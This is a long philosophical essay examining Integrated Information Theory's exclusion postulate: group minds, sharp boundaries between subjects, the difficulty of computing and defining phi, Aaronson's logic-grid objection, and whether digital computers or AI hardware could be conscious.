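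Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, imagines aliens that look like woolly mammoths but have ten million insects instead of neurons in their heads and humps. These "antheads" appreciate Shakespeare, hold political office and marry. He argues that materialists should count them as conscious even if the ants are conscious too. The United States also takes in information, represents itself and acts in a coordinated way, so he thinks materialists should probably count it as conscious. Under IIT, an anthead would have no experience if a single ant had more integrated information than the whole system, no matter how the anthead behaved.

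Schwitzgebel asks why IIT's supporters should reject group minds as absurd when they accept that a photodiode can have a little experience. This is a fair objection to relying on intuition, but Tononi and Koch also have a principled answer, that a nation has less integrated information (φs) than each citizen's brain. This is an estimate, since nobody has calculated φs for either, and the result might differ for a nation with different connections.

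Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, offers an anti-nesting principle that does not depend on such a comparison. A whole lacks a conscious state if two conditions hold:

- Some part plays a role that requires it to have conscious thoughts about the whole.
- Without a part in such a role, the whole would lose the organization that would otherwise give it that state.

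The United States could not function as it does if Americans had no thoughts about it, so it is not conscious. Antheads can be conscious, because the ants need no idea of the anthead they belong to and neurons could do the ants' work. Block's person stays conscious for the same reason.

These verdicts are more intuitive than those of either Putnam or IIT. Kammerer's principle would still allow that humans could be supporting a group mind now, as long as its organization did not depend on their thinking about it. Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replied that the principle may not rule out the consciousness of all actual groups. The principle also cannot replace exclusion as a rule for boundaries, because it only removes candidates that already qualify as conscious under some other theory and gives no way to choose between, say, a brain and the same brain without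 one neuron.

### The price of a sharp border

Schwitzgebel's main objection to exclusion is that if a country voted on so many measures, in such a well-connected way, that its integrated information approached that of a human brain, adding one more voter could make every voter lose consciousness. The extra voter would raise the country's integrated information above a brain's, as the last brain does in Mørch's grid. Schwitzgebel (2012) therefore writes in *Why Tononi Should Allow That Conscious Entities Can Have Conscious Parts* that exclusion "seems only to swap one set of counterintuitive implications for another".

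Ordinary elections do not pose this danger. One vote in millions rarely changes the result, so cutting off one voter would usually make almost no difference, and a system with such weak connections is unlikely to have a high φs. But the objection requires only that some possible network of people could pass the threshold, and IIT's supporters accept that two linked brains could.

They can reply that any theory on which subjects are definite must have a sharp transition somewhere. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) set out the options for a system that gradually changes from having no brain to having one in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole*. The system is a subject throughout, never is one, suddenly becomes one, or goes through a stage at which the number of subjects is indeterminate or between zero and one. Someone who thinks experience is always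 definite has reason to reject the last option, and few people would accept either of the first two for every such case.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson prefer the last option. They see no reason why subjects should always come in whole numbers, since on most theories the processes behind consciousness come in degrees. They argue that nobody being able to imagine being seven-eighths of a subject is no evidence that it is impossible. They treat IIT as an exception because its mathematics always gives a whole number of subjects, but they find the sharp lines this requires implausible. Defenders might compare the sudden switch to water freezing, but Schwitzgebel and Nelson answer that even such changes have intermediate stages when examined closely.

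The defenders' reply explains why there must be a sharp line, but not why so much should change there. If any φs above zero were enough for consciousness, a subject would also begin at an exact point, but with a φs close to zero. Under exclusion, a subject can end even though its integrated information has not fallen. In the example of the two units, each unit has a φs of 0.0203 both just before and just after it stops being a complex. This abrupt change comes from the comparison with rivals, not from the definiteness of experience.

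### How small minds combine into large ones

Sudden replacement has an advantage for panpsychists, who face the combination problem. If particles have simple experiences, something must explain how these give rise to a human mind. William James illustrated the problem in 1890 with twelve men who each think of one word of a sentence. However closely they stand together, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence.

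Exclusion gives a condition for when subjects combine. The parts of a system stop being subjects when the whole becomes a complex, so Mørch calls IIT a kind of fusion view. She also shows how IIT could help a rival approach, phenomenal bonding, which holds that some physical relation has a hidden nature that unites experiences. The causal relations within a complex could be that relation. Roelofs, by contrast, argues that subjects could form a single larger consciousness while remaining subjects themselves, which exclusion forbids.

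Mørch finds that IIT and Russellian panpsychism conflict over grain. Suppose a silicon brain and an organic brain work identically at the level of neurons, and IIT selects this level as the grain of both. Their experiences are then the same. But silicon and carbon atoms behave differently, and according to Russellian panpsychism, the experiential nature of things and the laws of nature together determine how things behave. The difference in behavior would have to come from experiences in the atoms or neurons themselves, and exclusion rules these out because they would overlap the experience of the whole brain.

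One could avoid the conflict by always calculating integrated information for particles, but Mørch thinks the drawbacks are too great. Human experience seems much coarser than events among particles, and its shortest distinguishable moments last at least a few milliseconds. At the level of particles, small groups of neurons might have more integrated information than the brain as a whole, which would leave thousands or perhaps billions of subjects in one head. She suggests modifying either exclusion or the rule for choosing the grain.

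Tononi and colleagues can avoid the contradiction because they do not think matter has an inner nature beyond its causal powers. But the two brains also raise a difficulty for their account of what exists. On that account, the two brains have the same causal structure, and nothing below the grain of that structure exists in its own right. The difference between silicon and carbon would then exist only for an observer. Yet heat or acid would affect silicon neurons differently from organic ones, so the difference could determine which brain survives a fire.

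## Whether the maximum is defined, unique and computable

The verdicts on linked brains, antheads and silicon neurons all depend on every candidate having a definite φs and on one candidate having the highest. Critics object that the search for the maximum takes too long, that φs has no value for real physical systems, that several answers can qualify equally well, and that brain researchers measure something else. A search that nobody can finish or a poor measurement would only keep people from finding the boundary, but if φs is undefined or its maximum is not unique, there may be no boundary to find.

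### The length of the search

A system of n units has 2ⁿ − 1 candidates, so twelve units have 4,095. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, which make about 8 × 10⁹⁰ candidates. A machine that had scored a billion billion candidates every second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10³⁵ of them. Scoring even one candidate requires a search over the ways to divide it. Twelve units can be divided into two or more parts in 4,213,596 ways, and each division allows several cuts. Considering different grains enlarges the search further.

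Researchers usually do these calculations with PyPhi, a free program from Tononi's group. Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *PyPhi*, report that its running time grows as n × 53ⁿ for n units and that its practical limit is 10 to 12 units. On 32 processor cores, it took about a second to find the main complex in a ring of three noisy majority gates, 16 seconds for five gates and 2.75 hours for seven. These figures are for IIT 3.0, in which the program had to work out each candidate's whole causal structure before comparing candidates. Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, estimate that the work grows only as 13ⁿ. Going from five gates to seven multiplied PyPhi's time by about 620, compared with 169 under their estimate and 3,900 under n × 53ⁿ.

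IIT 4.0 reduces some of this work because investigators can compare candidates by φs and unfold the causal structure of only the candidate with the highest value. But the number of candidates still doubles with each added unit. Albantakis (2025), one of the theory's developers, writes in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that rigorous application is feasible only for small networks of discrete units. Typical examples have three to six units.

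For a finite system at a single grain, the search ends because there are finitely many candidates, cuts and states. If the probabilities in the table are fractions, a computer can also determine whether two candidates tie exactly, since each value is a fraction times the logarithm of a fraction. So φs is computable in principle. The search over grains may not end unless something limits how many time steps a macro unit can span.

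A fact can be definite even if nobody can calculate it, like the digit of π in the 10⁹⁰th decimal place. Barrett and Mediano (2019) criticize the theory's mathematics in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, but they accept that "a physical system may instantiate its own maximisation" even if no outside observer could carry it out. IIT does not require a brain to search for the maximum either, since a set of units can have the highest φs whether or not anything has compared it with other sets.

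The counts above also measure only the work of checking every case, and they do not rule out a quicker method. PyPhi already skips any candidate in which at least one unit cannot influence another, even indirectly, because a one-way cut through such a set makes no difference to it. Mayeux's proof about rings avoids enumeration altogether.

One PyPhi option approximates integrated information by trying only the cuts that separate a single unit from the rest, which reduces the time for seven gates from 2.75 hours to about 38 minutes. Because it can miss the weakest cut, its result is an upper bound on the true value. Comparing the upper bounds of two candidates does not establish which has the higher value. To establish a boundary, an investigator needs a lower bound for one candidate that exceeds the upper bound for every competing candidate.

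### What bounds on Φ can settle

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2023) also look for upper limits on the theory's quantities in *Upper bounds for integrated information*. They call exact calculation infeasible for realistic systems and hope to replace it with estimates based on simple features such as the density and pattern of connections.

The bounds apply to Φ, the total for a complex's causal structure, and to its components. A complex of n units has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, and each can contribute a "distinction", a cause and an effect that the subset has within the complex. Any group of distinctions whose causes or effects overlap can contribute a relation. Five units allow 31 distinctions and more than two billion groups of them, while eight units allow 255 distinctions and about 6 × 10⁷⁶ groups. The upper bound on Φ therefore grows hyper-exponentially, and Mayeux gives it as proportional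 to n² × 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ.

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi prove that subsets that share units cannot all reach their individual maximum. An exclusive-or gate illustrates this kind of trade-off. If its two inputs are random, both together determine the output, but either one alone gives no information about it. The pair has a large effect on the output only because neither input has any effect alone.

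They expect the densely connected posterior and central cortex to have a "hyper-astronomical" Φ, and the many small complexes of the cerebellum to have very low values. If the difference is that large, even rough bounds on Φ could indicate which parts of the brain matter most. These bounds could not locate an exact border, because candidates are compared by φs rather than Φ. For n units (n ≥ 2), the 2023 formula limits φs to at most n(n − 1), the number of possible one-way connections. Deciding whether a neuron at the edge belongs to the complex means comparing the φs of two almost identical sets.

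### Systems with memory

The objection that the maximum may be undefined is more serious. The calculation of φs starts from the probability of each next state given only the present state. A description is Markovian, or memoryless, if the present state is enough to determine these probabilities. Barrett and Mediano argued that many descriptions of real systems are not Markovian and that Φ in IIT 3.0 is undefined for these systems. Barrett and colleagues make the same argument against φs in IIT 4.0.

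Suppose a lamp repeats a cycle of two steps on and one step off. If it is on now, it will be on at the next step only if it has just come on. The theory's table needs a single probability for going from "on" to "on", but the lamp's present state does not determine one. An investigator who watched the lamp would record 50%, but IIT does not allow observed frequencies. It requires the probability that would result from setting the lamp to "on", and the lamp could be set to either the first or the second "on" step.

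Whether the lamp has memory depends on how it is described. If it is described with three states ("off", "first step on" and "second step on"), the present state always determines the next. But IIT maximizes over all grains, and most systems have some grains with memory and some without. Barrett and Mediano conclude that a single grain with memory leaves the maximum undefined. Brains have grains with memory at many levels, from the currents in single membrane channels to the electrical activity recorded at the scalp.

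This conclusion is premature for finite systems. A defender can give the lamp's two "on" states equal weight, as the theory does with possible states elsewhere, which makes the missing probability one half. Marshall and colleagues' method for macro units similarly derives the coarse table from a complete table for the micro units. A defender could also exclude grains with memory from the competition. This would be riskier, since it might exclude the grains at which neuroscientists usually describe neurons, and the exclusion axiom doesn't obviously justify it.

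The reply by equal weights requires a bottom level that is both memoryless and finite. In Barrett and Mediano's own example, it is memoryless but infinite. A number rises or falls by one at each step, with equal probability, and a unit counts as on while the number is above some threshold. If the number is exactly one above the threshold, the unit has a 50% chance of staying on. If the number is any higher, the unit is certain to stay on. So the probability of staying on depends on where the number is likely to be. If it is equally likely to be in any of the first m positions above the threshold, the probability is

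1 − 1/(2m)

which is 0.5 when m is 1 and 0.95 when m is 10. Because the number can drift without limit, nothing fixes m, and no probability distribution gives equal weight to infinitely many positions.

Barrett and Mediano considered extending the present state to include the last k states, treating all such histories as equally likely, and checking whether the result converges as k grows. It does for some systems, but not for non-ergodic ones such as this random walk, whose statistics never settle. Kleiner and Tull, in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* (2020), suggested using whole future trajectories as well as the next state. Barrett and colleagues reply that the calculation still has to predict one part of a system without knowing the state of another. Assigning probabilities to the unknown part's present state is not enough if what happens next also depends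 on that part's past.

They suspect the only solution may be to calculate integrated information from the geometry of a system's present state, without referring to its past or future. Causal mechanisms would still matter, because only a system with complex mechanisms can get into complex states. But IIT equates physical existence with cause–effect power, so a version without causes and effects would need a different account of existence, and therefore a different argument for exclusion.

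### Continuous quantities

Many physical systems have infinitely many states. A neuron's membrane voltage, for example, varies continuously and has no precise upper or lower limit, so no distribution makes all its values equally likely. Calculating φs requires such a distribution.

Adding limits to a continuous quantity would not be enough to give "equally likely" a definite meaning, because someone must also choose a scale. Suppose we know only that a square's sides are at most one metre long. If every length is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the sides are shorter than half a metre. If every area is equally likely, the chance is 25%. An observer-independent boundary is supposed to avoid this kind of choice. Barrett and Mediano raise a related problem with dividing a continuous range into discrete states, since nothing in the theory determines where the divisions go.

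There might also be no maximum even if every grain has a value. For example, the sequence ½, ⅔, ¾, ⅘ and so on stays below 1 but has no largest member. Barrett and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the theory's quantities stay bounded as the states become finer. Marshall and colleagues' rule that every unit has exactly two states removes that problem, but an investigator could still choose ever smaller units and ever shorter time steps.

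The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, which Barrett and Mediano mention as a possible starting point for a repair, is defined over all grains. It measures how quickly a system generates new information, and its value is the lowest number that the rate at any grain never exceeds, even if no grain reaches it. This is acceptable for an entropy, but the exclusion postulate requires a single grain that has the highest value.

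In their formulation of IIT, Albantakis and colleagues avoid these difficulties by assuming a finite set of states and discrete time steps. They describe the smallest units, the "atoms" of cause–effect power, as hypothetical. Given those assumptions, every candidate has a φs. The best current physical theories, however, describe continuous fields in continuous time. Barrett and colleagues allow that space and time might turn out to be discrete at the smallest scales, but point out that IIT does not base its discrete mathematics on any such claim.

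Barrett has proposed rebuilding the theory on the electromagnetic field, which would remove the need to compare grains but not the need for a boundary. The candidates would be regions of space, and any region could be changed by an arbitrarily small amount to give another candidate, so a clear maximum might be harder to find.

The complaint about definition therefore bears on whether boundaries exist. If nature is fundamentally finite, discrete and memoryless, the theory's formulas apply to it, however impractical they are. Otherwise, the current formulas do not assign a φs to a brain, so no set of neurons has the highest one.

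### Ties between systems

Even if every candidate in a finite system has a value, more than one can tie for the maximum. Suppose three units form a line, A–B–C, in which A and C are exact mirror images. The pairs AB and BC must then have the same φs. Say it is 0.10, while the trio ABC has 0.08 and each single unit has less. The pairs share B, so they cannot both be complexes.

*System Integrated Information* specifies that overlapping systems that tie for the maximum exclude each other, and the search continues among the remaining candidates. Here, that makes ABC the complex, although its φs is lower than that of either pair. If the link between A and B became very slightly stronger, AB would become the complex and C would no longer be part of it.

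The rule gives a definite answer, and it reasonably treats mirror-image pairs alike, because nothing about the units could justify preferring one to the other. But it has the same flaw as Moon's rule for tied causes, so it needs a justification other than the principle of maximal existence.

Exact ties between systems mostly arise from perfect symmetry, which is easy to build into a diagram of logic gates but unlikely in living tissue. If the connection strengths of real neurons vary even slightly and independently, two overlapping sets of neurons would almost never have exactly the same φs. The objection from ties therefore shows that the exclusion postulate fails to determine a boundary in some possible systems, but it doesn't show that brains lack one.

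A candidate can also have several past or future states tied for the highest intrinsic information. The theory then uses the one that gives the highest integrated information. If states are still tied, φs is the same whichever state is used, so finding the complexes doesn't require breaking the tie. In one four-unit network in *System Integrated Information*, two past states tie as the cause and give the same φs.

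### Ties inside a system

Ties were a bigger problem in IIT 3.0. Moon and others had shown that a group of units within a system can have several equally good causes. To investigate how much this matters, Hanson and Walker wrote PyPhi-Spectrum, a version of PyPhi that follows every option at each tie instead of picking one.

The main example has an AND gate, A, and an OR gate, B. Each takes input from both gates, and both are off. Because A is off, the gates cannot both have been on one step earlier, which leaves three equally likely past states. One can read this as information about the past of A, of B, or of the pair, and the integrated information is 1/6 in each case. But the readings correspond to different probability distributions, which the rest of the calculation uses. In a simplified calculation with only this component, choosing the pair as both cause and effect gives 5/36, and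 choosing A alone gives 5/72.

When Hanson and Walker followed all the options, the system had 83 possible values of Φ, including zero, so the theory did not determine whether the system was conscious. They then examined ten systems from the literature. Only one, a pair of gates that copy each other, had a single value. Three had both zero and positive values. A three-unit part of a model of the yeast cell cycle had 244 values between 0 and 0.83, including the published value, 0.09.

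PyPhi-Spectrum may exaggerate the spread of Φ values. It compares every option for the intact system with every option for the cut system, so it can break a tie one way before the cut and another way after it. Requiring the same choice in both cases might eliminate some of the values.

None of the proposed rules for breaking these ties worked in general. PyPhi chooses the cause that involves the most units and, if several are the same size, takes the first on its list, so the result can depend on the order in which someone listed the units. Choosing the largest cause left a single value for each of the ten systems, but not for three fully connected majority gates. Moon's proposal to discard tied causes gave the AND–OR pair a Φ of zero, although cutting an input to either gate makes a difference. Krohn and Ostwald's proposal in *Computing Integrated Information* (2016), which adds up the integrated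 information values and ignores the shape of the distributions, also gave the pair a Φ of zero.

Hanson and Walker also argue that ties become more common as systems grow, because possible causes eventually outnumber possible values, but their count is mistaken. They assign n units of probability to n states and conclude that there are at most n² distributions, but n choices with n options each can be made in nⁿ ways. They also put the number of possible causes at n!, whereas a system of N units has only 2ᴺ − 1 subsets. How often large systems have such ties remains open.

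Their results concern IIT 3.0, in which the competition between candidates depended on Φ and therefore on every tie inside each candidate. IIT 4.0 compares candidates by φs instead, which an investigator can calculate without choosing causes for the subsets, so ties of this kind no longer affect where a complex ends. They can still affect its Φ, as Mayeux notes, and so leave open how much experience it has and what the experience is like.

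### The choice of formula

The formula itself is also not unique. Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, classified possible measures by how they divide a system, which probability distributions they compare and how they measure the difference. This gave 420 combinations, and requiring a few attractive properties reduced them to a handful. Barrett and Mediano objected that IIT 3.0's measure relied on a particular notion of distance between states that the axioms did not supply, and that different choices can lead to very different results even in small systems.

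IIT's developers accept that the theory needs a unique measure, because consciousness cannot vary with the measure someone happens to choose (*Mechanism Integrated Information*, Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues, 2021). They use the formula behind intrinsic information, which multiplies a probability by a logarithm, and prove that only a measure of this form meets three conditions. It is zero exactly when a system makes no difference, it rises when one adds reliable units and falls when one adds noise, and it applies to one specific state.

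This proof answers much of the objection about distance, but it covers only one component of φs. On the cause side, Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that intrinsic information is not strictly equivalent to the measure in the proof. The proof also does not cover the ratio that selects the weakest cut, or the 2026 differentiation requirement, which changed the winning grain for the two AND-like gates. Barrett and colleagues say that even a repaired version of the theory would need a proof that no other formula fits the axioms.

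There could still be a boundary if several formulas fit, because one of them might be correct. Hanson and Walker think experiments would be needed to identify it. But the axioms alone would not determine where a conscious being ends, which would weaken the claim that the boundary follows from the nature of experience.

### Proxies and approximations

Because these questions are unsettled, experimenters measure quantities they expect to rise and fall with integrated information. Some researchers describe these measures as approximations of Φ, but Barrett and colleagues argue that they are only proxies. An approximation requires two well-defined quantities and a known limit on how far apart they can be. Newton's theory of gravity approximates a rocket's path in this sense, because physicists can calculate how far its prediction can differ from Einstein's. A country's gross domestic product,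 by contrast, is a proxy for its standard of living, because it carries some information about how well people live but no formula connects the two.

By this standard, Φ has no defined value for a brain, so nobody can approximate it. Barrett and colleagues add that the existing measures reflect at most two of the theory's six axioms. When researchers applied several measures to the same simple models, some often rose while others fell. The most successful measure is the perturbational complexity index, which measures how varied the brain's electrical response is to a magnetic pulse. Some studies have related it to an earlier version of Φ in networks of logic gates, but no mathematical link exists for a realistic model of a whole brain.

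Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, who are proponents of the theory, call the measures in clinical use "crude proxies" of φs. The PyPhi software also offers an approximation, which ignores any component that appears only after a cut. Its developers say this is often accurate but gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value.

The difference between a proxy and an approximation limits what can be concluded from the data, but it is not evidence against the boundary. People could tell that one object was hotter than another long before anyone had defined temperature, but temperature was a definite quantity. Whether φs is a definite quantity for a brain depends on the unresolved questions about memory and continuity. Applying exclusion also requires finer measurements than most uses of a proxy. A single score for the whole brain may help to distinguish sleep from waking, but locating the edge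 of a complex would require detecting the difference in φs between a region of cortex and the same region without one neuron.

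## Verdicts on logic-gate grids and digital computers

Networks of logic gates avoid the problems with memory and continuous quantities that leave φs undefined for brains. A gate is either on or off, and its next state depends only on the present states of its inputs. IIT's formulas therefore apply directly to gates, and they imply two things that many people find hard to accept: a large grid of identical gates can be highly conscious while doing nothing useful, and a digital computer can behave exactly like a conscious system without being conscious as a whole.

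### Simple systems with enormous scores

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist* that a theory of consciousness should at least agree with common sense about clear cases, such as that people are conscious and that rocks and existing computers are not, or are barely so. He objected that some mindless systems score higher than people under IIT, though he did not mind that it assigns a thermostat a tiny amount of consciousness.

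To show this, he used a simplified version of Φ. Divide a system of n variables into two parts, A and B. Set A's variables at random, hold B's fixed, and measure how much B's next state varies. This is the effective information from A to B, written EI(A→B). Then do the same in the other direction and add the results:

Φ(A, B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

The system's Φ is this sum for its weakest division. As in IIT 4.0, a correction for size keeps the search for that division from simply splitting off one variable.

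Aaronson's example treats n numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and replaces them with the polynomial's values at n points. With three numbers a, b and c, the new values are a + b + c, a + 2b + 4c and a + 3b + 9c. The arithmetic wraps around at a large prime p, as a clock does at 12. Every output depends on every input, and the maximum possible information crosses any division of the system. All divisions therefore tie as the weakest, and Φ could be anything from 2 log₂ p to n log₂ p.

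Aaronson broke the tie by making half the outputs copies of the other half, which gives a Φ of (n/2) log₂ p. He found it ironic that he had to mix the information less thoroughly to guarantee a high score. IIT 4.0's rule for ties, applied to his original system, would give n log₂ p, twice as much.

Aaronson argued that with n at about 10¹⁴, the system's Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. Yet the system only evaluates a polynomial, an operation also used in the error-correcting codes on CDs and DVDs. He concluded that a high Φ might be necessary for consciousness but could not be sufficient.

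A physical gate has only a few inputs, so one might hope that Φ would fall once someone built the system from real gates. Aaronson replied that sparse networks can also score highly if they are expanders, meaning that any division into two large parts cuts many links. The effect of a network's shape is easiest to see by counting those links:

| Arrangement of a million gates | Fewest links cut by dividing it in half | Growth with n gates |
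|---|---|---|
| A line | 1 | None |
| A square grid | 1,000 | As √n |
| An expander | A fixed share of a million | As n |

Φ also grows this way in Aaronson's version. Exclusion does not help the theory here, because a system whose Φ rises with its size will tend to have a higher Φ than its parts.

### Tononi's conscious grid

Tononi accepted the result. He sent a 14-page reply within days, according to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, saying that an expander was unnecessary because even a flat square grid of exclusive-or gates would be conscious. Pruss (2024), in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, points out that even a grid in which every gate stays off has integrated information that grows as the square root of its size.

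Tononi defended the claim that a grid of logic gates can be conscious partly by describing the experience of looking at a blank wall. The experience seems empty, but it contains many locations, each to the left or right of others, above or below them, near or far. IIT requires a physical structure that accounts for these relations, and a grid has the right structure whether its elements are on or off. Aaronson replied that the fact that seeing a wall feels like something does not imply that being a wall does. He also asked why a line of gates should not be conscious, since looking at a rope is a structured experience too.

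IIT's supporters have since associated a chain of units connected in one direction with the feeling that time flows, as Barrett and colleagues explain. But an open chain has a φs of zero, because a one-way cut through it makes no difference. It can contribute to an experience only as part of a larger complex, so the association does not imply that Aaronson's line of gates is conscious by itself.

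Tononi's other main defence was that science often overturns common sense, as when people learned that the Earth orbits the Sun. Aaronson replied that if a new thermometer gave a lower reading for boiling water than for ice, people would conclude that it measures something other than temperature, because cases like these fix what "temperature" means. He thought the meaning of "conscious" was fixed in the same way.

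He also accused Tononi of using common sense selectively. Tononi counted it as a success for IIT that the cerebellum, which contributes little or nothing to consciousness, is poorly structured for integration. But if intuition cannot show that a grid is unconscious, it cannot show that the cerebellum lacks a separate consciousness. This is a good reply. Patients who lose their cerebellum remain conscious, which is evidence that it lies outside the person's complex, but not evidence about whether anything else in the skull has experiences.

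### What an inactive grid would experience

Barrett and colleagues offer a different defence, arguing that a high Φ need not mean a rich mental life. They consider a grid whose gates are all inactive. Its structure would correspond to an empty expanse of space, with no objects, colours or sense of time. Its state would never change, so the experience would never develop. They suggest describing consciousness over a period with several measures, such as the average Φ, how much the contents vary, and how complex their structure is. The grid would score highly only on average Φ.

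They even say that the grid would have an experience when someone first assembled it and no further ones while it stayed inactive. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, which assigns an experience to a system's present state, so the experience should apparently last as long as the state does.

Their defence is also weaker for active systems. Aaronson's original example transforms data, and a grid with changing inputs would pass through many states. Only its uniform structure would then count against a rich experience. The defence also leaves it unclear what it means for Φ to be the quantity of consciousness, as IIT claims. One critic quoted in Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* wondered what it could mean for a grid to have ten times the "amount" of consciousness of a fully awake person. Barrett and colleagues agree that it is unclear which aspect of experience Φ captures.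 They still find a conscious grid counterintuitive, but consider it a smaller problem than a grid with unlimited consciousness.

### How noise limits the grid

The idea that a grid's score has no limit assumes gates that never fail. In IIT 4.0, the formula multiplies every loss by selectivity, the probability of the expected next state. If each of n exclusive-or gates has a probability ε of error, the probability that all of them are right at once is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Cutting an input to such a gate costs at most one bit, so

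φs ≤ n(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand, this limit peaks at about 368 for 1,000 gates and is below 0.5 for 10,000. Past a certain size, smaller patches can therefore have more integrated information than the whole grid, and exclusion would split the grid into patches. This explains Tononi's reply to Mørch that noise stops a grid's integrated information from growing.

Under the 2026 revision of φs, a grid of perfect gates scores zero at that grain. The revision also tightens the limit for noisy gates by capping the grid's φs at −n log₂(1 − ε). Together with the earlier limit, this keeps φs at or below log₂ n, which is less than 47 for 10¹⁴ gates, whatever the error rate.

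Neither limit applies to Φ, which under the 2023 definitions is in the tens of millions for Mayeux's ring of 20 exclusive-or gates. Aaronson's objection therefore still holds in a narrower form. Noise restricts how large a conscious grid can be, but a small, useless network can still have an enormous Φ.

Aaronson also suggested that existing computers could easily run his system with n = 10¹⁴. According to IIT, this would not produce the high φ, because a program that performs the calculation is not a physical network in which 10¹⁴ parts influence one another. The relevant φ would be that of the computer's circuits.

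### A computer that simulates four units

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an example from the IIT literature in which three small networks carry out the same function and go through the same overall states, but their parts interact in different ways. The second network has the same φs as the first, but a simpler causal structure and therefore a lower Φ. The third has a φs of zero and splits into two smaller complexes.

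Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) made the same point with a computer in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*. They took a system of four on/off units, PQRS, which forms a single complex, and designed a basic stored-program computer to simulate it. The computer, which keeps its instructions in memory and carries them out in sequence, has 117 units and produces exactly the same outputs as PQRS. But as a whole it has a φs of zero, and it breaks up into small complexes. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, give the Φ of PQRS as 391.25 ibits and that of the computer as less than 6.

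The difference comes from the wiring. In a typical stored-program computer, the clock sends timing signals to the other parts but need not receive any back. The memory that holds the program supplies instructions, and running the program need not alter them. Any set that combines such a part with the units it controls has a φs of zero, because a one-way cut between them changes nothing. Only small groups with internal feedback, such as the circuits that store a single bit, can form complexes.

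A new program changes the contents of the memory but adds no connections. If no path leads back to the clock, separating the clock from the rest makes no difference in any state of the machine. Findlay and colleagues therefore conclude that the computer breaks up into the same small complexes whatever it simulates, whether four gates or something far more complicated. They add that a computer might simulate the neurons of a human brain, and so reproduce a person's behaviour, without having the person's experience.

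The comparison needs updating, however, because PQRS is deterministic, so under the 2026 revision its φs is also zero at the level of its four units. The verdict on the computer still holds, since the revision adds a requirement and cannot raise a φs of zero. Restoring the contrast would require repeating the analysis with a noisy version of PQRS.

### What integration decides and what exclusion decides

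The integration postulate alone establishes that the computer as a whole is not conscious. Its φs is zero, so it fails even the most permissive rule, under which any positive value is enough for consciousness, without any comparison to other sets. Someone like Blackmon, who accepts overlapping minds, can therefore agree with Findlay and colleagues about the whole machine.

Exclusion determines which fragments count as subjects. Without it, two memory units that influence themselves and each other could count as three minimal subjects; with it, they could count as only one or two. Across a whole computer, exclusion reduces many overlapping candidates to a set of separate fragments, but it does not affect whether the machine has a mind comparable to a person's.

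Exclusion may matter more in real electronics, where influence rarely runs strictly one way. A gate that receives a signal draws current from the gate that sends it, and all the gates on a chip share a power supply. At a fine enough grain, an entire chip could therefore have a very small positive φs. The permissive rule would count that chip as a subject, if only barely. Under exclusion, the chip would not be a subject if some fragment of it had a higher φs.

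### Software, ordinary chips and neuromorphic chips

If IIT is right, no program is conscious, because a program is not a set of physical units with causal power of its own. Only the hardware that runs it can be conscious. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), which defends the theory, predicts that a physical computer would break down into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, regardless of the software. Tononi and Koch draw the same conclusion even when the software perfectly simulates a human brain.

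Chandaria and colleagues give two reasons to expect a low Φ in current AI systems: their networks are largely feedforward, meaning that signals pass through them in one direction, and they run on chips that fetch and execute instructions one after another. For IIT, the second reason matters more, because a feedforward network and one full of feedback loops can run on the same chip without changing its wiring.

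IIT's developers are more cautious about real machines than about the 117-unit example. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) say that performing functions, however complex, does not make a computer conscious. They leave open whether any computer's physical causal power makes it conscious. Nobody has calculated φs for a commercial processor, which has billions of transistors.

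Under integrated information theory, consciousness does not require living tissue. According to *What we are is more than what we do*, a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as a person. Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons, are the most plausible way to build such a system. But if a neuromorphic chip uses one circuit to update many artificial neurons in turn, those neurons do not influence each other directly, and the chip has the same problem as an ordinary computer.

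Aaronson was willing to treat a high Φ as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. This would avoid the conclusion that the grid is conscious, but consciousness would still depend on hardware. A 2014 comment on Aaronson's blog notes that a brain simulation would then be conscious only if the computer running it happened to have a high Φ. The same program might meet this condition on a grid of gates but not on a laptop.

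### Replacing neurons one at a time

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, challenges this rejection of functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system does and not on what it is made of. He uses versions of an old thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with electronic devices that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, so the person behaves normally throughout and reports no change. If the process ends with a conventional computer that simulates the whole brain, IIT implies that the person's consciousness nevertheless ended somewhere along the way.

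Under the theory, whether the complex survives depends on how the devices work. If each one counts as a valid unit and has the same connections as the neuron it replaces, the complex can survive with its structure intact. But a device that contains a small conventional processor may fail the theory's test for macro units, because some of its parts may be more integrated than the whole device. A device that failed would drop out of the complex. As more neurons were replaced with such devices, the complex would shrink and perhaps split, and because of exclusion, one more replacement could abruptly change the number of subjects.

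Functionalists find this absurd, because the person would still sincerely say "I am conscious" after it had stopped being true. IIT's supporters can reply that a functional duplicate is built to produce the same words, so its words are no evidence either way. That reply is consistent, but it implies that the mechanisms behind a person's reports would work just as well without the experience, which makes it harder to explain why people's reports about their experience are so often right. Critics use the related unfolding argument to question whether IIT can be tested at all.

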